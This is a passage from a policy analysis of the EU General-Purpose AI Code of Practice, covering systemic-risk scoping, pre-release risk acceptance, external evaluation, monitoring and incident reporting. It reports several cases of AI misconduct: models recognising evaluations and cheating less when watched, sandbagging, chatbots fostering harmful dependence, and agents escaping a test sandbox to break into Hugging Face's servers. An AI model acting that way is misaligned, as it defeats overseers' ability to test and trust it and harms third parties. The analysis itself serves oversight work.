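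| Significant impact on the EU market | The model has millions of users, and widespread illness burdens employers and health services | Serious harm is rare and affects individuals, with no visible effect on the market |
| Spreads at scale across the value chain | Many companion apps run on the same model and share its faults | The harm comes from each app's character, advertising and age checks |

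The signatory could investigate the first condition by comparing the new model with an older one. Suppose it simulates 10,000 long conversations between each model and distressed users, and the older model encourages users to cut off their friends in 200 of them. If the new model does so in 600, the risk is specific to advanced capabilities on the comparative reading. If it does so in 205, the signatory has a good argument for dropping the risk, even though the new model might harm many more people because more people use it. If the number falls to 50 because the new model is better at recognising distress, the risk is clearly not specific in this sense.

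Measure 2.1 does not prescribe which older model the signatory should use as a baseline, and the choice affects the result. A comparison with last month's leading model would probably show little difference, while a comparison with a three-year-old model might show a large one. Since Article 3(65) is about capabilities at the frontier, the sensible baseline is a model well below the frontier.

The argument that the app is to blame is only partly convincing. An app developer chooses the character's personality and decides whether to admit children, but it may be unable to correct a model that flatters users. Recital (b) also prevents the signatory from ignoring companion apps that it can reasonably foresee.

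Two of the contributing characteristics favour including this risk: its reach, and its irreversibility in cases where users die by suicide. Asymmetric impact may also apply, because a single training decision that makes a model more flattering affects all its users at once. Speed supports inclusion less strongly, since dependence usually develops gradually.

Part of the risk may still enter through the fixed route. An AI companion that uses intimate details to stop millions of users from cancelling their subscriptions could fall under harmful manipulation, which covers personalised targeting of large populations. A model that worsens users' delusions by agreeing with everything probably would not, because its behaviour is not strategic.

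A signatory with a large consumer audience could therefore reasonably drop the risk only if it had evidence like the comparison above. A provider whose customers use its model almost entirely for programming can justify dropping it more easily, as long as its usage data show this. Forbidding companion apps in its terms would not be enough if developers build them anyway.

The DSA addresses this problem more directly. Hacker and colleagues explain that it requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks to public health and minors, including serious mental harm, whether or not those risks are specific to the most advanced technology. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, a provider that embeds its model in such a service is presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. No such DSA assessment covers a stand-alone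 companion app with a few million users.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

The drafters published drafts of the Code on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). All three had two tiers of risk. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) report in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that the third draft renamed the lower tier from "additional" to "optional" and moved discrimination into it from the compulsory tier. Two of the three took part in the drafting, and Caroli had helped write the Act as a European Parliament staff member.

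| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | The same four |
| Other risks, including those to fundamental rights | A list for "potential consideration" | Examples that signatories must draw on when they compile candidates |
| Test for assessing another risk in full | Specific to high-impact capabilities | The three essential characteristics, including specificity |

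The final Code also names public mental health, economic security and concentration of power, none of which appears in the optional list as Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues reproduce it. Signatories must now follow a procedure that includes rights, but the condition critics objected to most remains. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human-rights group WITNESS, welcomed the final text as an important answer to civil society's demands. Hacker and colleagues are less satisfied because they think the indirect route leaves it uncertain whether providers will consider discrimination, false statements or environmental harm at all.

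The most detailed criticism is *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group. It notes that Article 3(65) expressly mentions fundamental rights and that recital 110 gives harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of systemic risk. CDT objects to a further test for each of a model's risks when the model has already passed one to enter the systemic-risk class. Because systemic risks increase with reach under recital 110, CDT argues that scale alone can make an old problem systemic.

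That argument makes sense as policy but is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording. A model's reach can establish an impact on the market, but Article 3(65) also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

CDT has a better argument that meets the drafters' test. It cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that pattern holds for today's leading models, this form of discrimination increases with capability and could qualify as a systemic risk even on the comparative reading. A signatory could check this with the kind of comparison described for companion chatbots.

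International practice is also disputed, because Article 56 requires codes of practice to take international approaches into account. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues trace recital 110 to the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI, which covers privacy and discrimination. They add that Yoshua Bengio, who helped draft the Code of Practice, edited the International AI Safety Report, which also covers bias and privacy. This coverage shows that experts take those risks seriously, but not that the risks are specific to frontier capabilities, which is a condition set by EU law.

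The drafters based their choice largely on that condition. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs call specificity the "core component" of the definition. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier.

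Their other main reason was that different laws deal better with the remaining risks. The third draft mentioned the Act's own rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the DSA and the Digital Markets Act. CDT replied to each in turn:

- Many products built on a systemic-risk model are not high-risk systems. Even for those that are, the system's provider only has to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information.
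- Regulators decide case by case how the GDPR applies to a model, so a provider has little certainty about what it must do.
- The DSA's risk assessments cover only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act covers only designated "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

Later events have both weakened and strengthened this argument. The high-risk rules, the Act's main protection against discriminatory hiring tools, have been postponed to December 2027, which leaves a long period without that protection. But the Digital Omnibus has strengthened system providers' right to obtain information from model providers, and it bans systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The drafters were right that banning a product can sometimes work better than assessing the model's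 risks, but such a ban does not address bias that comes from a model's training.

*Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), from the children's-rights group 5Rights Foundation, responds to two further explanations. The first is that harm to rights arises more clearly in finished systems than in models, and the letter answers that it arises at both levels. The second is that following safety frameworks companies already use would "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible". This would let the companies' earlier priorities determine what the law covers, which is a poor reason for leaving a risk out. A joint letter from CDT (2025) warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks that providers had chosen.

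Some critics thought the draft demanded too much. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that some provisions were overly complex or went beyond the Act, and would use up limited resources for risk management. A longer compulsory list of risks would have added to that burden. The European Commission maintains that the Code creates no duties beyond those in the Act, which limited what the drafters could add.

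Others doubted the evidence for the compulsory risks themselves. In its response to the first draft, CDT (2024) saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models significantly increased cyber or CBRN risks compared with existing technologies. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the third draft, raised concerns about defining risks outside an established scientific consensus. The doubts about cyber offence now look weaker, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

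### Whether the open route binds anyone in practice

A signatory has to look for systemic risks beyond the four specified ones, but it may finish without adding any. It has an incentive to add none, because for each added risk it must develop scenarios, run evaluations and justify its decision about whether the risk is acceptable. Leaving a risk out has no consequences for the company unless the AI Office objects.

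Company frameworks published before the final Code suggest which risks providers choose to cover when nobody requires more. According to 5Rights Foundation, only one of the industry frameworks mentioned in the explainer to the third draft set out to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Meta's and Google's frameworks were among those that left out bias and discrimination.

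A template from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows what a Framework based on the final Code might look like. METR wrote it for a hypothetical developer and drew mainly on the Safety and Security chapter. A later version details the four specified risks and adds that the developer will identify "any additional systemic risks specific to the model's capabilities". A company could adopt that sentence without ever naming a fifth risk. However, the template is only an example, and a general Framework would not necessarily show which risks a signatory had considered and rejected for a particular model. The Model Reports that signatories send to the AI Office would be better evidence.

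The AI Office has some influence over how signatories use the open route. Measure 1.4 gives it access to each signatory's unredacted Framework within five business days of the signatory confirming it. The Office can also publish findings on a risk, such as the effect of companion chatbots on mental health. Signatories must take those findings into account under Measure 2.1, though they could still conclude that the risk is not systemic.

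Article 55 requires the provider to assess any risk that meets the conditions of Article 3(65), even if the provider dropped that risk after following its own procedure under the Code. To enforce this, the AI Office would have to prove that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, which is difficult while the meaning of "specific" is unsettled.

Moving a risk into Appendix 1.4 would avoid that argument for signatories. The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027. However, updates may not bind every signatory. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) notes in its preamble that signatories would still need to sign any update, so a company that disliked a longer list of risks could decline it.

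## How a provider judges whether a risk is acceptable before release

Once a signatory has listed a model's systemic risks, it must decide whether they are low enough to release the model. It does this through a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. Measure 1.2 of the Code requires a full assessment at least before release, but the signatory can reuse any parts of earlier assessments that still fit the model.

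### From a scenario to an estimate

Measure 2.2 requires signatories to develop scenarios of how each identified risk might lead to harm. For cyber offence, a scenario might involve a small criminal group with ordinary programming skills that uses the model to find flaws in hospital software, then locks the hospitals' data and demands a ransom.

Under Measure 3.1, the signatory gathers information that does not depend on its own model. It can search incident databases, interview experts and check what rival models can already do. For the hospital scenario, it would want to know how many groups attempt such attacks each year, how often they succeed and how much recovery costs.

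The signatory then evaluates the model under Measure 3.2. Samwald and colleagues list methods including question sets, red-teaming (in which testers attack the model) and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Here it could plant flaws in a copy of typical hospital software and count how many the model exploits.

Risk modelling, under Measure 3.3, connects these results to real harm. The criminals have to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, enter the network and spread through it before anyone notices. If they usually fail to enter the network, a model that is excellent at finding flaws and writing code to exploit them may add little risk, and one that makes entry modestly easier could matter much more.

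Measure 3.4 asks for an estimate of how probable and how severe the harm is. Suppose 20 groups try this attack each year and each success costs €50 million. The expected yearly damage is the number of attempts times the success rate times the cost:

| Invented case | Success rate | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Groups work without the model | 10% | €100 million |
| Groups use the model without its safeguards | 30% | €300 million |
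| Groups use the model with its safeguards working | 15% | €150 million |

Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to report the risk both with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully elicited. In this example, the safeguards prevent three quarters of the damage the model would otherwise add, so the case for release depends heavily on them.

The Code also accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate". Loss of control has little history from which to calculate a frequency, so a number may imply more precision than the evidence supports, but estimates in words are harder to check. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The labels show that the estimate rose but not by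 how much.

### What replaces the intended purpose

Without a stated use to test against, a model's provider needs other starting points, and Appendix 3.2 of the Code gives it two.

Evaluators must be at least as good at getting dangerous abilities out of the model as the attackers in the scenario they are assessing. The Code of Practice calls this task elicitation. If a criminal group could retrain the model, give it hacking tools and let it try thousands of times, asking it a few questions through a chat window is too weak a test.

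Evaluations must also reflect the setting in which people will probably use the model. Evaluators must give the model tools and supporting software equivalent to those in the integrations the signatory plans or is considering. They must also cover integrations that people already use with similar models, if the signatory knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. A company that advertises its model as a writing assistant would therefore have to test it with the ability to run code if customers commonly give competing models that ability.

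Measure 3.2 adds open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed task. It is the only part of the evaluation that does not require someone to have anticipated the danger.

The signatory can't test only the version the public will use, because the Code's glossary defines "model" to include the most advanced versions, versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use.

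These rules give evaluators a starting point but don't make clear when they can stop testing. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. This is only partly true of signatories, whose Model Reports must explain how they scored each evaluation and what they assumed about the model's use. Measure 10.1 also requires them to keep track of key decisions in case the AI Office asks. But no measure specifically requires a signatory to explain why it stopped testing when it did, and the public sees at most a summary.

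### Risk tiers and the safety margin

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk into its Framework and justifies them. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how much systemic risk is acceptable.

For the four specified systemic risks, the criteria must include risk tiers. A signatory defines these tiers by what a model can do, and may also use the model's propensities or risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Framework must estimate when the signatory expects to reach that tier and describe the safeguards that would then be needed. For other risks, a signatory can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

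Anthropic's tiers for chemical and biological weapons are a real example. The company sets them out in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) last revised with effect from 8 July. Its September system card describes and applies them as follows:

| Tier | What the model can do | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Give real help in making a known weapon to a person with basic technical training | Reached |
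| CB-2 | Take the place of the scarce experts on whom the development of new weapons depends | Not reached |

As Measure 4.1 requires, the tiers are defined by capabilities and include one that the model has not yet reached. It is less clear whether the tiers are measurable. No test directly shows that a model can replace a rare expert, so evaluators must infer this from easier tasks, and Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain of its judgement.

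A provider can sometimes still release a model that reaches a risk tier. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to the general public with additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted users get direct access to it. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google has added tracked tiers below its main thresholds for CBRN and misalignment. A company can use these lower tiers to notice rising risk before its model reaches a main threshold.

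The signatory must include an appropriate safety margin when it applies its criteria, but the Code does not set the margin's size. The margin has to allow for the model improving after the tests, evaluators underestimating its abilities, and attackers getting around the safeguards. For example, a signatory that considers a 30% success rate in the hospital test unacceptable might act at 20%.

Anthropic says it chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards because the model had become more capable, and that this margin means its filters will keep blocking some harmless requests.

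Signatories can also change their tiers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Three versions of the company's policy took effect between late April and early July. A company can have good reasons for such changes, for instance if researchers learn that attackers are held back by lacking a different skill. But it also has a commercial reason to change a tier that its model is approaching. The Code allows this if the signatory explains the change in a changelog and keeps its criteria justified.

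### The duty not to proceed

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, both individually and overall. The rule covers developing and using the model as well as releasing it, so a signatory cannot comply by keeping a dangerous model for internal use. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It can also withhold the model, restrict access to it or withdraw it.

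Providers already commonly restrict the release of their most capable models. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google decided in September to withhold Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the general public for the time being.

The signatory itself decides whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the day of release and does not have to approve it first. A cautious company and a careless one could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same test results. The AI Office could object only after release, unless it had learned of the problem earlier.

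### What the Model Report must justify

Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to contain a detailed argument for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The report must also describe how the signatory decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

The signatory must then state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. In the hospital example, the argument might be that safeguards keep the criminals' success rate at 15%. That argument would fail if someone published a reliable way around those safeguards, or if a new tool let the model enter hospital networks without human help. Either event could require the signatory to reopen the assessment after release.

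The Code requires a signatory to say, before it has a product to defend, what would prove its judgement wrong. This is one of the Code's better ideas, but its value depends largely on how the conditions are worded. A condition such as "if the risk increases significantly" is almost useless, because the signatory can always dispute that the increase is significant. The AI Office can check a more specific condition, such as a published bypass that works on more than half of harmful requests.

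Anthropic's *Risk Report* is a public example of a similar argument. Its case on misalignment rests on separate claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. To make this a useful condition under Measure 7.2, a signatory would have to say how much recognition, or what change in behaviour, would invalidate the argument.

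### The reduced track for "similarly safe or safer" models

A company that releases a small, cheap model alongside its flagship may not need to repeat everything. Appendix 2 lets it compare the new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets these conditions:

- The signatory foresees no materially different scenario for the risk.
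- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant, state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- Nothing else the signatory knows about the new model suggests a materially higher risk, such as weaker safeguards or access to more tools.

The signatory still has to identify and analyse the new model's risks, but it does not need external evaluators for that risk before release. If the model qualifies, the signatory also does not have to publish a summary of its Model Report.

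To use a model as the safe reference, a signatory must know it well, which the Code assumes for the company's own models, and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The signatory must also either have completed the full assessment and sent the AI Office a Model Report, or have released the model before the Code appeared in July 2025. A model from early 2025 can therefore serve as the safe reference even if nobody assessed it under the Code. The case for its safety then depends partly on the absence of known problems, which is weak evidence if nobody looked for them.

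Providers of today's frontier models can make little use of the exception, because their models score far above anything from early 2025 on relevant tests. It matters more for small models and for risks that benchmarks measure poorly. A new companion chatbot could match an old one on every benchmark and still manipulate its users more effectively, although a signatory that knew of the difference would have to take it into account.

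Risk could also increase gradually through a chain of comparisons. Model B may be slightly more capable than reference model A, and model C slightly more capable than B. The Code is unclear on whether B, which skipped parts of the full assessment, may become the reference for C. The exemption exists to avoid repeating an assessment, so the safer reading is that C's provider must compare C with A.

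### Whether the tests can support the decision

Public benchmarks cover the Code's list of risk sources unevenly. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from common benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities in the Code. More than half of the relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI autonomously, all of which matter for loss of control.

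The study examined general benchmarks, which were not designed for this purpose, so developers may still have suitable tests. The contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) list threat modelling, capability assessments and external testing for CBRN risks, in addition to static question sets. The gap in the benchmarks is more worrying for the reduced track, where much of the comparison relies on lightweight benchmarks. A signatory that relied on popular benchmarks could call two models equally safe without measuring any ability related to loss of control.

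Specialised tests have a different problem. They become too easy as models improve. To show that a model has not reached a tier, evaluators need tasks that it can't do but a model at that tier could. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not find one with those tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this conclusion partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

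### When the model suspects a test

Even a hard and relevant test can mislead if the model detects the test and behaves unusually well or deliberately performs badly (sandbagging). In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

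A model could consider in every run whether it is being tested and still behave identically each time. The 96% figure therefore shows that evaluators can no longer assume the model mistakes a test for real use, but it does not measure how inaccurate their results are.

Two posts on the forum LessWrong come closer to that question. The first, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2 with interpretability tools. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic's system card for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. A signatory needs that estimate to choose a sensible safety margin.

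In a small experiment on cheating, described in the second post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into a shortcut, then added one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that sentence, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Anyone who saw only the runs with the added sentence would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the experiment used the sentence that had seemed most revealing in earlier work, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

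The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming, and Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise that risk. Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have both internal and external validity. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test, and external validity means it is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. A signatory can support external validity by recording how the test environment differs from real use. For Fable 5.2, the signatory could also compare runs the model recognises as tests with runs it does not.

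Some of the tools for judging a model's risk are getting weaker. The glossary suggests that evaluators use a model's written reasoning to check results, if it represents what goes on inside the model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Evaluators will probably need to rely more on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams should get access to these where appropriate.

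### External evaluators

A company that wants to release its model has an interest in reassuring results, so Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to use independent external evaluators for each systemic risk, in addition to their own teams. The evaluators must have expertise in that risk and experience in testing models, and they must protect the information they receive. They must also be independent of the signatory in their finances, management and operations, and reach their conclusions free from its control.

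A signatory to the Code has to give evaluators enough computing power, enough time and adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code sets out at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. That is long enough to adapt a test, discover that a software bug has lowered the scores and run the test again.

Outside the reduced track, a signatory can go without external evaluators only if it searched early and failed to appoint anyone qualified. One example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while few organisations can test for risks such as nuclear ones, but a signatory could exploit it by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept.

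Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the outside evaluator METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research. METR did this under an unpaid agreement, using API access and some information from Anthropic. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. This kind of evaluation can inform a decision about loss of control, but it provides little evidence about CBRN or manipulation, so a signatory would need other evaluators for those risks.

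Anthropic had even more power over a METR review of its August *Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Appendix 3.5 did not apply because the review assessed a document and did not test a model. In an evaluation under the Code, a veto would be hard to reconcile with Measure 7.4, under which external evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings.

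The signatory also chooses who tests its model, but must explain the choice in the Model Report. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The Code permits this if another qualified evaluator covers the same risk, so a company can pass over the institution most likely to find a problem.

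## What providers must monitor and report after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to carry out post-market monitoring from the day they place a model on the market until they retire it. They must use it to check the predictions they had to make before release about how people would use the model and how well its safeguards would hold.

Under the rules drafted by Samwald and colleagues, signatories monitor a model to check whether a systemic risk may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs updating. They must also use their best efforts to collect evidence for their forecasts of when a model will reach the next risk tier.

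### What signatories have to monitor

A signatory gathers information about the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. If successful attacks increased in the hospital example, the signatory would have reason to think its estimate of a 15% success rate was too low.

Measure 3.5 gives eleven examples of monitoring methods. Signatories can collect user feedback, open anonymous reporting channels and pay people who find flaws. They can search software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse. They can also analyse logs in ways that protect privacy, record breaches of their terms of use, and read the hidden reasoning of models whose weights are not public. A signatory must take these examples into account but does not have to use any particular one.

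A provider has to monitor the model inside its own products, so a company with a popular chat assistant can't rely on bug reports and academic studies alone.

Reading a random sample of conversations would reveal little about rare misuse. If an assistant handles 100 million conversations a day and one in a million helps an attacker, 100 a day are harmful, but a daily sample of 10,000 would include one only about every 100 days. An automated filter can check every conversation, but if it wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it produces about 100,000 false alarms a day. Even if it catches all 100 harmful conversations, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. Monitoring at this scale depends on what the company does with the alarms as well as on having a filter.

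### Free access for outside evaluators

Signatories must also give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to its written reasoning, if available. Evaluators must get the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards too, such as a "helpful-only" version that the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests. By comparing the two, they can tell whether the model fails to help an attacker because it lacks the ability or because its safeguards work. The duty does not apply to a risk for which the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

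The signatory publishes its criteria for selecting evaluators, and can set stricter criteria for access to the less protected version, which would be dangerous if it leaked. The Code does not specify how many evaluators are adequate, so a signatory could admit very few.

Evaluators admitted by a signatory have better protection than many outside reviewers get by contract. The signatory may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing its models or publishing their findings. It may not train its models on their tests without permission. Its disclosure policy can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless exceptional circumstances require longer, for instance if publication would materially increase the risk. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats.

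### What the provider cannot see

How much a provider can learn about a model's use depends largely on who runs it.

| Who runs the model | What the provider can usually observe | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| The provider, in its own assistant | Conversations, use of tools, patterns across accounts | What users do with the answers |
| The provider, through an API | Requests and answers, subject to its privacy promises | The customer's product and the people it affects |
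| A cloud company | Whatever the contract entitles it to | Most individual conversations |
| Anyone, because the weights are public | Public discussion, research, malware, reported incidents | Almost all use and most modifications |

Even with complete API logs, a provider can misjudge how its model's outputs are used. The provider of the model behind a CV-ranking tool might see thousands of reasonable-looking scores without learning that recruiters reject everyone who scores below 70.

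Developers of open models have the most trouble monitoring use after release. Perrigo (2026) notes in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that users can sometimes remove these models' guardrails. Someone who does this on their own computer sends no data back to the developer. But outside researchers can study an open model without asking permission, and the Code accepts public weights as a way to give evaluators access. The developer of an open model may therefore learn more from independent research than a closed competitor does, though far less about actual use.

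Measure 9.1 partly makes up for these gaps. Signatories must review sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and must tell customers and users how to report problems directly. Recital (j) explains that signatories need to record relevant information before an incident happens, because logs may be scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of it.

### What counts as a serious incident

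In July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's duty, in Article 55(1)(c), is to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Article 3(49) defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
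- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Because the definition of a "serious incident" refers to AI systems, a model's provider may have to report harm that occurs in another company's product. If a user of a companion app dies by suicide after the chatbot encouraged it, the provider of the underlying model must consider whether to report the death, even though another company developed the app.

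DLA Piper (2025) observes that many terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident are undefined or vague, which makes it hard for companies to set up reporting procedures. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) interprets the definition for high-risk systems under Article 73 but expressly excludes the duty in Article 55. For systemic-risk models, the Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. Its fields follow the Code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

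The Code's glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and they may have to update the Model Report after one, but they do not have to report it to the AI Office as an incident. The AI Office may first learn of near misses when a later incident causes harm, because the report on that incident must include any related patterns from monitoring.

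### Deadlines and contents of the reports

Measure 9.3 turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines for signatories:

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

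The reporting deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. Suspecting involvement with "reasonable likelihood" is enough, so a signatory cannot wait for proof. A signatory that monitors poorly will learn of incidents later and so have a later deadline, but the poor monitoring may itself violate the Code.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. In it, the signatory also states what it has done or plans to do, and what it recommends that the authorities do. A root-cause analysis can come later, covering the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. While the incident remains unresolved, the signatory updates the report at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution.

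For example, a signatory that learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a serious cyberattack must report it by 6 March. If it reports on 6 March, an update is due by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. At least at first, the signatory itself judges whether this has happened.

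The Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but Article 3(49) of the Act does not list them. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over the Code's terms, so a signatory could argue that a breach is reportable only if it also causes one of the four harms listed in the Article. That reading would make the five-day deadline much less useful, since companies often need weeks to establish what a breach has damaged. It also fits badly with recital (i), under which signatories should interpret the Code by its purpose. But a court deciding whether a company broke the *Act* would have to start from Article 3(49).

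### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity abilities when AI agents running on them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Experts cited in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* saw two familiar dangers in the incident: loss of control and the use of models for cyberattacks.

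The break-in fits the Code's five-day category well. The two-day deadline applies only to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and nothing about the servers or the copied code suggests that. The 15-day category might also apply, for instance if the copied data included personal information, but the five-day deadline would still hold.

The Act's own definition is harder to apply. Hugging Face suffered a serious intrusion, but whether copying code and credentials is "serious harm to property" depends on whether the term includes data and repair costs.

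#### Whether internal testing counts

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the break-in "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, points to two obstacles to applying the Act. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model is placed on the market, and Article 55(1)(c) ties the reporting duty to market access. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment.

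Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but this exception gives the AI Office little help. Agents attacking another company's servers were plainly operating outside the laboratory. However, Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system "for its intended purpose". A general-purpose model has no intended purpose in the Act's sense, and nobody at OpenAI meant to test the agents on Hugging Face.

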